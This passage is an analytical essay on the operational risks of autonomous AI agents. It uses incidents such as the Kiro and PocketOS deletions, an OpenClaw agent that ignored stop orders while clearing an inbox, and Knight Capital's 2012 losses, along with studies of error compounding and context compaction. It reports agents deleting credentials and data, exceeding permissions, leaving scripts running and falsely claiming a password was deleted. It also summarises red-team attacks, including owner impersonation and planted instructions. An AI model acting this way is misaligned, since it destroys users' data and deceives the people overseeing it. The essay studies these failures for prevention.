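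Inside a company, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, because an agent has no job to lose. Amazon attributed the Kiro interruption to user error. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Amazon is laying off staff, pushing the rest to use AI and then blaming them for failing to supervise it. His article is a polemic, but it points to a real difficulty, since an engineer who oversees several agents may be formally responsible for hundreds of commands she never saw.

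### GitLab's deleted database

Amazon defended Kiro by saying that any tool or person could have caused the same interruption, which is also the bluntest argument that these failures are not new. On this view, bad permissions and missing backups cause the accidents, and it hardly matters who or what sends the command. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* partly supports this view. It reports that Kiro had operator-level permissions and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the interruption. Even Quinn does not think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous.

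The best example on Amazon's side is a 2017 outage at GitLab. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how spam and a background job overloaded the company's main database server one evening. The job was trying to delete a GitLab employee's data, because a troll had reported the employee for abuse and somebody had accidentally scheduled the account for removal. Under the load, a second server that held a live copy of the database fell too far behind to catch up, and engineers had to rebuild the copy from scratch.

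The copying program needed an empty directory, so an engineer wiped the one on the second server and started the program, which appeared to hang. The engineers raised a limit on connections, lowered another setting because the database then refused to restart, and traced what the program was doing, but none of this helped. The program was behaving normally. It waits silently until the main server starts sending data, but GitLab's instructions did not explain that.

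At about half past eleven, an engineer guessed that earlier attempts had left files behind and wiped the directory again, this time on the main server by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two, but about 300 GB of data was already gone.

GitLab then found that the backups did not exist. The daily backup program was the wrong version for the database and stopped with an error, and the mail system rejected the emails that should have warned GitLab. GitLab had not enabled disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed that the other backups were enough. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups. GitLab restored its data from a copy that an engineer had made six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying it back from slow disks took around 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it had permanently lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and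 roughly 700 user accounts, but not the code that customers stored there.

The GitLab and PocketOS incidents have most features in common, including an obstacle in a routine job, a deletion that took seconds and a copy that survived by luck. GitLab's engineers also improvised, trying one fix after another, so improvising is not unique to agents. The objection correctly explains why the damage was so great.

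### Old weaknesses, new searcher

The objection is less convincing as an explanation of why the agent issued the destructive command at all. Gizmodo replied to Amazon that a person could have made Kiro's error, but an agent did. That is true, but one case cannot show that an agent was more likely than a person to make it.

A forgotten key in a file does no harm until someone or something finds and uses it. Companies have always had such keys, mostly without incident, because scripts don't look for them and employees either don't know about them or regard them as off limits. An agent reads through files as part of its work and may use any key that lets it continue. At PocketOS, a script with the wrong credential would have stopped with an error and left the token unused. When security teams plan for people who search for weaknesses, they mostly have attackers in mind, but an agent can do the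 same searching with an employee's permissions while trying to finish her task.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. The study gave four agent products harmless tasks in 500 test scenarios and recorded how often an agent did something outside its task. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory that contains two junk files and other items, including the only copy of the live system's credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials. Across all scenarios, the three products that let agents act freely overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. The fourth, which stops to ask, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

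Amazon can fairly cite these figures as support, because permission design mattered more than the choice of model. But different models in the same product differed by as much as 15.9 percentage points. Permissions cannot explain that difference, or why the agents chose to delete the credentials. A cleanup script with the same access would have deleted only the kinds of file its author had listed.

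### How much of the claim survives

Unlike scripts and controllers, agents can carry out a series of actions that nobody wrote, reviewed or tested, and correcting a line of code will not reliably stop this from happening again. The difference from chatbots is just as large when an agent runs unattended, but it shrinks as a person approves more of the agent's actions.

These failures differ least from human slips, because people also misread instructions, improvise and work on the wrong machine. The combination of traits in an agent is new. It can improvise, works at close to a script's speed, runs in as many copies as a company will pay for, and has only the information about the business that comes from its training, its instructions and the files it happens to have read. A new employee has many of the same gaps, but few companies would give one unsupervised administrator access on the first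 day.

Some of the usual remedies also depend on a human operator. After the 2017 deletion, GitLab planned to change the command prompt so that engineers could see more easily which server they were using, and it preferred this to blocking dangerous commands. A clearer prompt helps someone who is tired and confused late at night, but it helps an agent only if the harness passes the prompt to the model and the model acts on it. GitLab also resolved to test its backups automatically and make someone responsible for them, which would help whether a person or an agent had run the command.

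## How do errors compound when an agent acts faster than people can respond?

The deletions at GitLab and PocketOS each took seconds, too little time for anyone to stop them. When one irreversible action does all the damage, a faster response makes no difference. The expected loss depends on how likely the agent is to take that action and how much the action can destroy.

Other accidents build up gradually. Suppose the online shop lets an agent approve refunds, but the agent has misread the policy on delivery charges and occasionally pays a customer too much. Each overpayment is small, but they add up until somebody notices and switches the agent off, so the total loss depends as much on how quickly people respond as on how good the agent is.

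### Rate, chance, loss and time

A simple formula describes the gradual kind of accident:

expected loss = action rate × chance of harm per action × loss per harmful action × time to stop

The expected loss is the average loss over many repetitions of the same situation. Time to stop runs from the first harmful action until someone halts the agent, so the formula gives the loss that follows that action. The same multiplication also works for any period when nobody can step in, as in the example below.

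Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, each harmful action costs $500, and people need 15 minutes to stop the agent. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Actions in 15 minutes | Expected harmful actions | Chance of at least one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one action a minute | 15 | 0.0015 | 0.15% | $0.75 |
| One agent, two actions a second | 1,800 | 0.18 | 16% | $90 |
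| 100 agents, two actions a second each | 180,000 | 18 | Almost certain | $9,000 |

In the middle row, the chance that all 1,800 actions are harmless is 0.9999^1,800, or about 84%, which leaves a 16% chance of at least one harmful action. The fast agent has the same chance of causing harm with each action as the slow one, but it takes 120 times as many actions before anyone can react. Halving either the agent's speed or the time needed to stop it would halve the expected loss.

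The rate should include only actions that can do harm, which are mostly those that change state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them changed anything outside the agent itself. An agent can therefore be very busy and still have a low rate of potentially harmful actions. A low rate can also hide large changes, since a single database command can alter a million rows.

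The average loss can also be misleading. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 harmful actions cost nothing and the other destroys a database worth $500,000. The average is still $500, so the table doesn't change, but a company that plans for frequent small losses will be unprepared for a single large one. Such an accident is of the sudden kind, so shortening the time to stop does very little.

### Why long runs rarely stay clean

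Small error rates also add up within a single job. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long a job an agent can complete at a given accuracy. If p is the chance of getting a step right and s is the required success rate, the longest job is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, an agent that is right 99% of the time can manage 69 steps. At 99.9% it can manage 693, and at 99.99% about 6,900. The paper presents this as good news, because a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a short test can multiply the length of job an agent can finish. But by the same formula, a company that wants 99% of its 1,000-step jobs to be free of errors needs an agent that errs about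 once in 100,000 steps.

Agents correct many of their own mistakes, so the calculation's assumption that one error ruins the job is often false. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs. Each run had one critical error, and the agents later repaired 205 (62%) of the other 331. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within a run to see whether recovering from an earlier error helps with a later one. Agents recovered from 57% of the later errors, and from 76% when both errors were of the same type. On average, they recovered from 72% of their errors in successful runs and 38% in unsuccessful ones.

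So 37% is too low as a forecast of how many jobs get finished, though it may not be too low for jobs finished without harm. An agent that deletes the wrong file, notices the mistake and continues another way has recovered by these studies' measure, but the file may still be missing.

### Ord's half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time-horizon data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard rate, for each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's chance of success then falls with task length along the same curve as radioactive decay, and METR's 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

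Ord's model predicts how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it for 80%, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The model gives 19 minutes at 80%, a difference well within the noise. METR later estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, for which the model gives a 99% horizon of less than five minutes.

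Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), which accepted a reanalysis of METR's data using a more flexible curve with an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. The reanalysis put k at around 0.6 for every model and 0.37 for people. Compared with a constant hazard, this makes agents look better on very long tasks but worse on short ones. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 drops from under five minutes to about 17 seconds. Ord notes that METR's own curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had warned that its data could not support confident estimates even at 95%, so none of these 99% figures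 is reliable enough to plan around.

It is also unclear whether the hazard rises or falls as an agent works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't. Suppose an agent fails half of all tasks quickly and hardly ever fails the other half. Almost all of its successes on long tasks will come from the easy half, so its success rate levels off as tasks get longer, and the agent seems to become safer the longer it works, even though the hazard within each task could be constant or rising.

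Zhao gets around this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard falls, the second hour is easier than the first, so two one-hour successes should be rarer than one two-hour success. In METR's earlier data release, five frontier models succeeded on both runs too often to fit a falling hazard. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and the early result might only mean that the time a task takes humans is a loose measure of how hard it is for a model. Zhao's analysis is a persuasive correction to Ord's February article, but it doesn't establish that agents get worse as a task goes on.

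All of these curves measure failed tasks, not harm. In METR's tests, an agent fails if it gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, which in a real company might cost only the fee for the model. An agent can also do harm while completing a task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. To make room, it cleared the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It built the project and passed the automatic check, but the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. A time horizon therefore cannot stand in for the chance of harm in the loss formula.

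### When one error leads to another

In practice, an agent that misreads a file goes on to act on the misreading, so one error can lead to others. The analysis so far has left this out by treating errors as independent. A simple model from epidemiology shows how these follow-on errors affect the total number of errors.

Let R be the average number of further errors that each error causes directly. The first error causes R more, those cause R², and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, counting the first error, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1−R). With R at 0.5, each original error leads to a total of two, so the 18 harmful actions in the table become 36. With R at 0.9, they become 180. If R is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until somebody stops the agent.

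When R is above 1, the time it takes to stop the agent matters far more than the loss formula suggests. Suppose R is 1.2 and each round of follow-on errors takes a minute. There will have been about 16 errors after seven minutes and about 87 after 15. Stopping the agent at seven minutes instead of 15 therefore prevents about four fifths of the errors, compared with about half if the errors were independent.

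Some recent measurements come close to giving R for real agents. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that models made a mistake in 3.1% of reasoning steps that followed a correct step, and in 8.9% of those that followed an error. Errors were almost three times as likely after an error, but R depends on the difference between the two rates, which is 5.8 percentage points. If an error affects only the next step, R is about 0.06 and each error leads to about 1.06 errors in total, counting itself.

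The corresponding ratio in longer, more realistic work is much higher. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, most of them around 30 steps long, and counted 6,967 mistakes. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. They don't calculate R or an equivalent, but their averages allow a rough estimate. About one step in eleven was a mistake. Combined with that ratio, this implies an error rate of 4% to 5% after a correct step and over 50% after a wrong one. R is then around 0.5, which means each new mistake leads to about two in total, counting itself.

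That estimate is probably too high, because an agent given a task that is too hard for it will make several mistakes in a row even if none causes the next. But it could also be too low, because it ignores errors that appear many steps later. *ReCAPA* (2026) proposes a measure that would capture these by comparing the chance of an error several steps after an initial error with the chance when there was no initial error. Adding up the differences over all later steps would give the total number of extra errors.

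An agent's errors often surface long after it makes them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent stores a wrong result, such as a table with a filter missing, and builds on it as if it were correct. As the work grows, the agent tends to make local fixes without rechecking its assumptions. In 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues traced the original fault to a point 18% of the way through the typical run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the agent's own record already contained evidence of the error, such as a contradictory message, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study relied on another language model to do the tracing, and it covered only failed runs, so it excludes those in which an agent saw the evidence and corrected the error. Still, an early fault that stays hidden can cause further errors for most of the run.

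An agent takes one step at a time, so if an error could affect only the next step, R (the average number of further errors each error directly causes) could not exceed 1. For errors to run away, one error has to cause several others, which can happen when an agent writes a wrong value into something that many later actions read, such as a price list.

### Models that read their own mistakes

An agent can make a mistake by relying on an earlier wrong result. Sinha and colleagues asked whether the mere presence of earlier errors in a model's context also makes it more likely to err.

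They designed a task so simple that skill would hardly matter. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly. But when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, got the total wrong within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas the 37% calculation assumes it stays constant.

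The model's accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Length alone lowered accuracy somewhat, even when the history had no errors. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect of errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but errors in the history still affected them.

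Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Most agents now run on models that reason in this way, but that may not solve the problem.

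Tests from 2026 are less reassuring. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models reasoning problems together with failed attempts at solving them. Performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the new errors were similar in structure to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful checks removed the effect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that reasoning models made fewer mistakes than ordinary ones but were no more resilient after making them, although both kinds were more resilient when writing code. The second result is weaker because it compares models' answers with their own earlier ones, and a hard question will produce errors both early and late.

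The difference may lie in the tasks. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the thinking models never referred back to their earlier answers, which does no harm when the task is to add one more number. An agent repairing a server can't ignore its earlier steps, because it needs a record of what it has already tried. This makes it more like Cheng's models, whose context included failed attempts at the same problem. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that deciding what counts as a wrong step in such runs is subjective.

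There are partial remedies. In the adding task, removing older turns from the model's view helped a good deal, but this only works when the model doesn't need them. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, and some models made new arithmetic errors while checking. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that training on examples with planted errors made models much more robust to bad material in their input, but did not reliably make them better at correcting themselves over several turns. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models that confidently catch an error in someone else's text often miss the identical error in their own reasoning. Changing the label showing who wrote the text made them more likely to point out the error but not to reach the right answer, because they had often already corrected it silently.

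An error can therefore cause another in two ways, and both count toward R. The agent may build on the wrong result, and it may also make more mistakes on unrelated steps. The second effect looks modest in current models.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The record of one accident in conventional automation gives the number of actions, the amount lost and the time taken. No published account of an agent accident gives all three. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

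Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and send them to the stock exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

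In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme on the New York Stock Exchange. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Orders for the new scheme began to arrive on the morning of 1 August. From about 8:01, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for each parent order. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering more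 than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares.

SMARS completed nearly 1,500 unwanted trades a second at an average loss of about $115 each, which cost Knight about $10 million a minute. Each trade was unremarkable on its own. Once Power Peg was running, each trade was almost certain to do harm, and the total loss depended on how fast SMARS traded and how long Knight took to stop it.

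Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up at the start of the 45 minutes, as soon as the market opened. The position was in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. They tried to find the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

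One attempted repair made matters worse. Staff apparently suspected the new code, which was in its first day of use, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old code on those servers too, so further parent orders set off Power Peg there. In terms of the model, the response to the first error caused more errors of the same kind.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 accident, the first time it had enforced its market access rule.

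The comparison with agents has limits. SMARS repeated one fault exactly, whereas an agent's mistakes vary, so some may be harmless. Agents are also much slower. At two actions a second, an agent would need about 23 days to make 4 million trades. But an agent can write and start a script that runs as fast as any other program. It can also do what Knight's staff did and make a plausible change to a live system before finding the cause of the problem, and it can do so within seconds of the first error.

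## What does lasting, unattended access add to the risk?

Knight lost about $10 million a minute until it stopped its system, but harm from lasting access can also build up slowly. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of failures that users reported, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent did not check the amount of data, the pricing tiers or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated some other services and gave no warning. Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 for an environment that should have cost about $30.

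The agent made its mistake while setting things up. The charges would have continued even if the agent never ran again, because the database stayed in place and the account was still being billed for it. The database cost about 50 cents an hour, so checking the bill after one week would have limited the loss to roughly $90. A person could have made the same choice and forgotten about it, but they would probably have seen a price if they had used the supplier's website.

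### Keys that outlast the task

At PocketOS, Crane's token for managing web domains still worked when an agent with a different job found it. Permissions also accumulate. Suppose the online shop gives its agent access to server settings in March, to orders in April to investigate complaints, to the mailing system in June and to refunds in August. Each decision is reasonable. Nobody removes the permissions later, because removing them might break something and leaving them causes no immediate problem. By December the agent might have ten permissions, while a typical task needs two. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of permissions, since two permissions make one pair and ten make 45. Reading customer records and sending email are each harmless alone, but an agent that can do both can send one customer's details to another.

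The agent that uses a credential can change too. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point out that an agent can remain fully authorised and still become unsafe, for instance because its supplier updates the model. The shop allowed its agent to issue refunds based on how it behaved in August. If the supplier replaces the model in October, the new model will have the same permission even though nobody at the shop has tried it. The argument is sound, but there is little evidence on how quickly agents drift. Marín and Chaudhary rely on a simulation of 847 workflows and on a laboratory study that did not measure drift.

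### Agents left running

The slow agent in the earlier calculation took one action a minute and had an expected loss of 75 cents over 15 minutes. If it runs unattended from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, it takes 3,780 actions and its expected loss is $189. That is about twice the expected loss from an agent that works 120 times as fast but is stopped after 15 minutes.

When an agent runs unattended, the user also loses the chance to object. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent clearing out expired logs also deletes normal ones, and the user finds out too late.

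*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory study that Marín and Chaudhary cite, tested six OpenClaw agents that ran around the clock on isolated cloud machines. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and had email accounts, a chat server and their own storage. They could run commands without restriction and edit their own memory and operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers probed them for two weeks. The resulting eleven case studies show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are, because the team looked for examples and did not try to estimate rates.

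In nine of the eleven cases, a tester was trying to provoke a failure. One impersonated an agent's owner and got the agent to delete its own files. Another invented a deadline and obtained emails containing bank details. Testers also filled a mail server with large attachments, planted instructions in a document that an agent consulted, and used guilt to get an agent to erase parts of its memory. These cases matter for security but are weak evidence about well-meant use. The two cases without an attacker are weak evidence about persistence too. In one, the model's supplier cut off answers on politically sensitive topics with an "unknown error". In the other, one agent successfully taught another to download research papers.

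Some of the failures in the hostile cases could have happened without hostility. An agent called Ash published a report on its work that named six researchers without their consent. A researcher who was not Ash's owner also sent it a fictional password and then asked it to delete the email, a request that a nervous colleague might well have made. Ash had no tool for deleting one email, so it reset its whole mail setup after she had approved the idea twice. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. Ash claimed to have deleted the password, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

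A tester started the loop that lasted nine days by telling Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The instruction had no stopping point, and the agents followed it for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, which is less than a coding agent can use in an afternoon. Marín and Chaudhary write of "infinite loops lasting nine days", which makes it sound worse than it was. The idea for the test came from a false alarm, when the owner saw two agents writing back and forth, panicked and shut Flux down. The owner later learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

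An earlier attempt in the same series is more worrying for ordinary users. The tester asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When the tester asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly mentioned wasted resources and processes that are hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running. The tester was hoping for a loop, but a user who only wanted to monitor a file would have got the same two scripts.

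The agents in the study did less unattended work than its set-up suggests. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and it can start jobs at fixed times, but both features often failed during the two weeks. People initiated most of the agents' actions. Even when an owner told an agent to act on its own, the agent usually asked for detailed instructions.

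### Mistakes that the agent writes down

On Monday, the shop's agent noted that the stock import starts at 2 a.m. and planned a restart for 4 a.m. on Friday. If someone reschedules the import on Wednesday to start at 3:30 a.m., the note becomes outdated and the restart interrupts the import. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with a stored memory. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always act on the new information, and they had particular trouble when one change made other memories wrong as well. The shop's agent might therefore correctly report the import's new time and still restart the service at 4 a.m.

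False information can stay in an agent's memory and cause errors. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false values in the memory of an agent that works with text and images. The failure rate rose by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the false record. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the false values were still in memory. The test used one model in 20 scenes, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

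A mistake in memory can also raise R, the average number of further errors that each error causes, because agents read the same note in many later sessions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop, in which an agent works from a mistaken note and then stores new notes based on that work. Deleting the original note would leave the later ones in place. But *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that an error's influence generally fades as the interaction continues, although errors that entered through memory lasted longer than those that spread through the user's next questions.

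An agent can also turn a limited permission into a general one when it condenses its notes. A manager might tell the shop's agent that it can skip approval for refunds under $50 during the Christmas rush, which could later become "refunds under $50 need no approval" in the notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an overview of research, calls this authority collapse and reports that it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with what it authorised eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

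### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was working on her email. Her posts, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces, say that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It began clearing out the inbox anyway. Her screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she ordered it to stop, but it carried on. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and killed its processes.

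The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its apology, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the researcher could probably have recovered most of them.

Yue blamed context compaction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's working record. OpenClaw shortened the record, and her instruction was lost. She had given the instruction only in the chat. A rule in the agent's memory file would have survived, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If Yue is right, more weeks of testing would not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

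Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she says she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find. She thought she might have missed something but had not yet worked out what. The agent's answer also seems to contradict her explanation. When she asked whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just restated the instruction, so the reply is no better evidence than the confessions at Replit and PocketOS.

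Compaction is also a poor explanation for why the agent ignored her orders to stop, because they were at most a few minutes old. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current series of commands. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Each of her messages contained other words.

### What compaction leaves out

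A model may overlook an instruction in a very long record. Compaction can delete the instruction altogether, which *Governance Decay* (2026) treats as a separate problem. A better model might overlook fewer instructions, but it still could not follow one that is missing from its input.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example much like Yue's. Compaction turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam, and when the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. On this paper's tests, compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. For constraints from real coding sessions, the best result was 28.6%.

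*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found smaller losses. Agents worked under three rules and had lost about one after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. These figures imply that each compaction after the first removed only about 7% of the remaining rules on average, so a rule that gets into the first summary has a good chance of staying. The large gap between the two papers' results suggests that losses depend heavily on the model, the compaction method and the kind of rule.

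In real sessions, compaction also dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A summary written to help an agent finish its task will naturally keep more about the task itself. Scores on standard tests barely changed when the researchers forced compaction, so a company that tracks only how many jobs its agents complete would probably not notice that the agents had lost their restrictions.

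*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that most user constraints survived compaction when a separate step extracted them and kept them in view. Another method replaces old tool results with placeholders and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Agents using this method solved as many coding problems as agents using summaries, and cost less to run.

### Does memory prevent more errors than it causes?

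An agent that knows a system has to guess less about it. Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting workspaces let agents keep their context and monitor their progress. Some of the accidents support this argument. Grigorev's accident began when Terraform had no record of what it had built. The PocketOS agent assumed that deleting a "staging volume" would affect only staging, and an accurate note about the volume might have prevented the deletion.

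Agents of Chaos also contains evidence that memory can reduce risk. An agent called Ash refused privileged requests from a tester who had changed his display name to the owner's, because it saw that his user ID was different. When the tester opened a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted him as the owner. In another test, an agent called Mira moved a file for a researcher, while a second agent, Doug, refused. The two agents later exchanged information about this, and Mira adopted Doug's more cautious approach.

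Whether an agent's note helps depends on how often the fact it records changes. Suppose, for illustration, that a fact has a 2% chance of changing each week, and that an agent without a note would guess it wrong 20% of the time. The chance that the note is out of date after t weeks is 1 − 0.98^t, which reaches 20% after about 11 weeks. After that, the agent would do better to guess than to trust the note. Checking the live system would usually be more reliable than either.

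*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that once facts had reversed, agents whose memory could only grow did worse than agents with no memory, while removing contradicted entries kept agents accurate. In *MemDoctor*, false values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. Memory is therefore probably worth having if something keeps it up to date and the agent can check it against the system itself.

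This is a good argument for letting agents keep notes, but it does not justify standing credentials or long unattended runs. If the shop's agent had a credential that expired after each task, it would lose the right to delete the orders database but keep its notes on how the database works.

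## How often do agents cause damage, and how serious is it?

Expiring credentials and careful note-keeping take time and money, so a company deciding whether to use them needs to know how often agents do damage. The accidents described so far can't show this, because people wrote about them for being dramatic. Researchers have also collected users' complaints, examined records of ordinary use and set agents harmless tasks in a laboratory. This work shows that agents fairly often do things nobody asked for, and that some of the results are serious. But it doesn't measure how likely an agent with access to a live system is to damage it in a given month.

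### 547 complaints on GitHub

The most systematic collection of failures comes from Al Hasan and Biswas, the source of the case about the forgotten $375-a-month database. They started with 19 AI systems on GitHub, a site where developers host code and users report problems as "issues". They dropped six systems whose issues were mostly about interface bugs and installation, and collected 16,586 issues from the other 13. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use, which left 789. The first author and two annotators read those, removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational effects, and confirmed 547 failures.

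They also screened 68,816 academic papers and kept 185 to compare what researchers study with what users complain about. The overlap was small. None of the 185 papers dealt with destructive operations or with agents bypassing access controls, although both were common in the complaints. Ten papers dealt with copyright violations, which appeared in one complaint.

The study sorts failures into 33 types under seven headings. One issue can count under several types, so the numbers below add up to more than 547.

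| Dimension | Most frequent failure types, with number of issues |
|---|---|
| Behavioural alignment | Violated constraint or instruction (221), explanation that doesn't match the work (34), error hidden instead of fixed (13) |
| System safety | Destructive operation (134), broken operating system or deployment process (24), exhausted computing resources (14) |
| Security and privacy | Authorisation bypass (100), leaked secrets (44), insecure code (41) |
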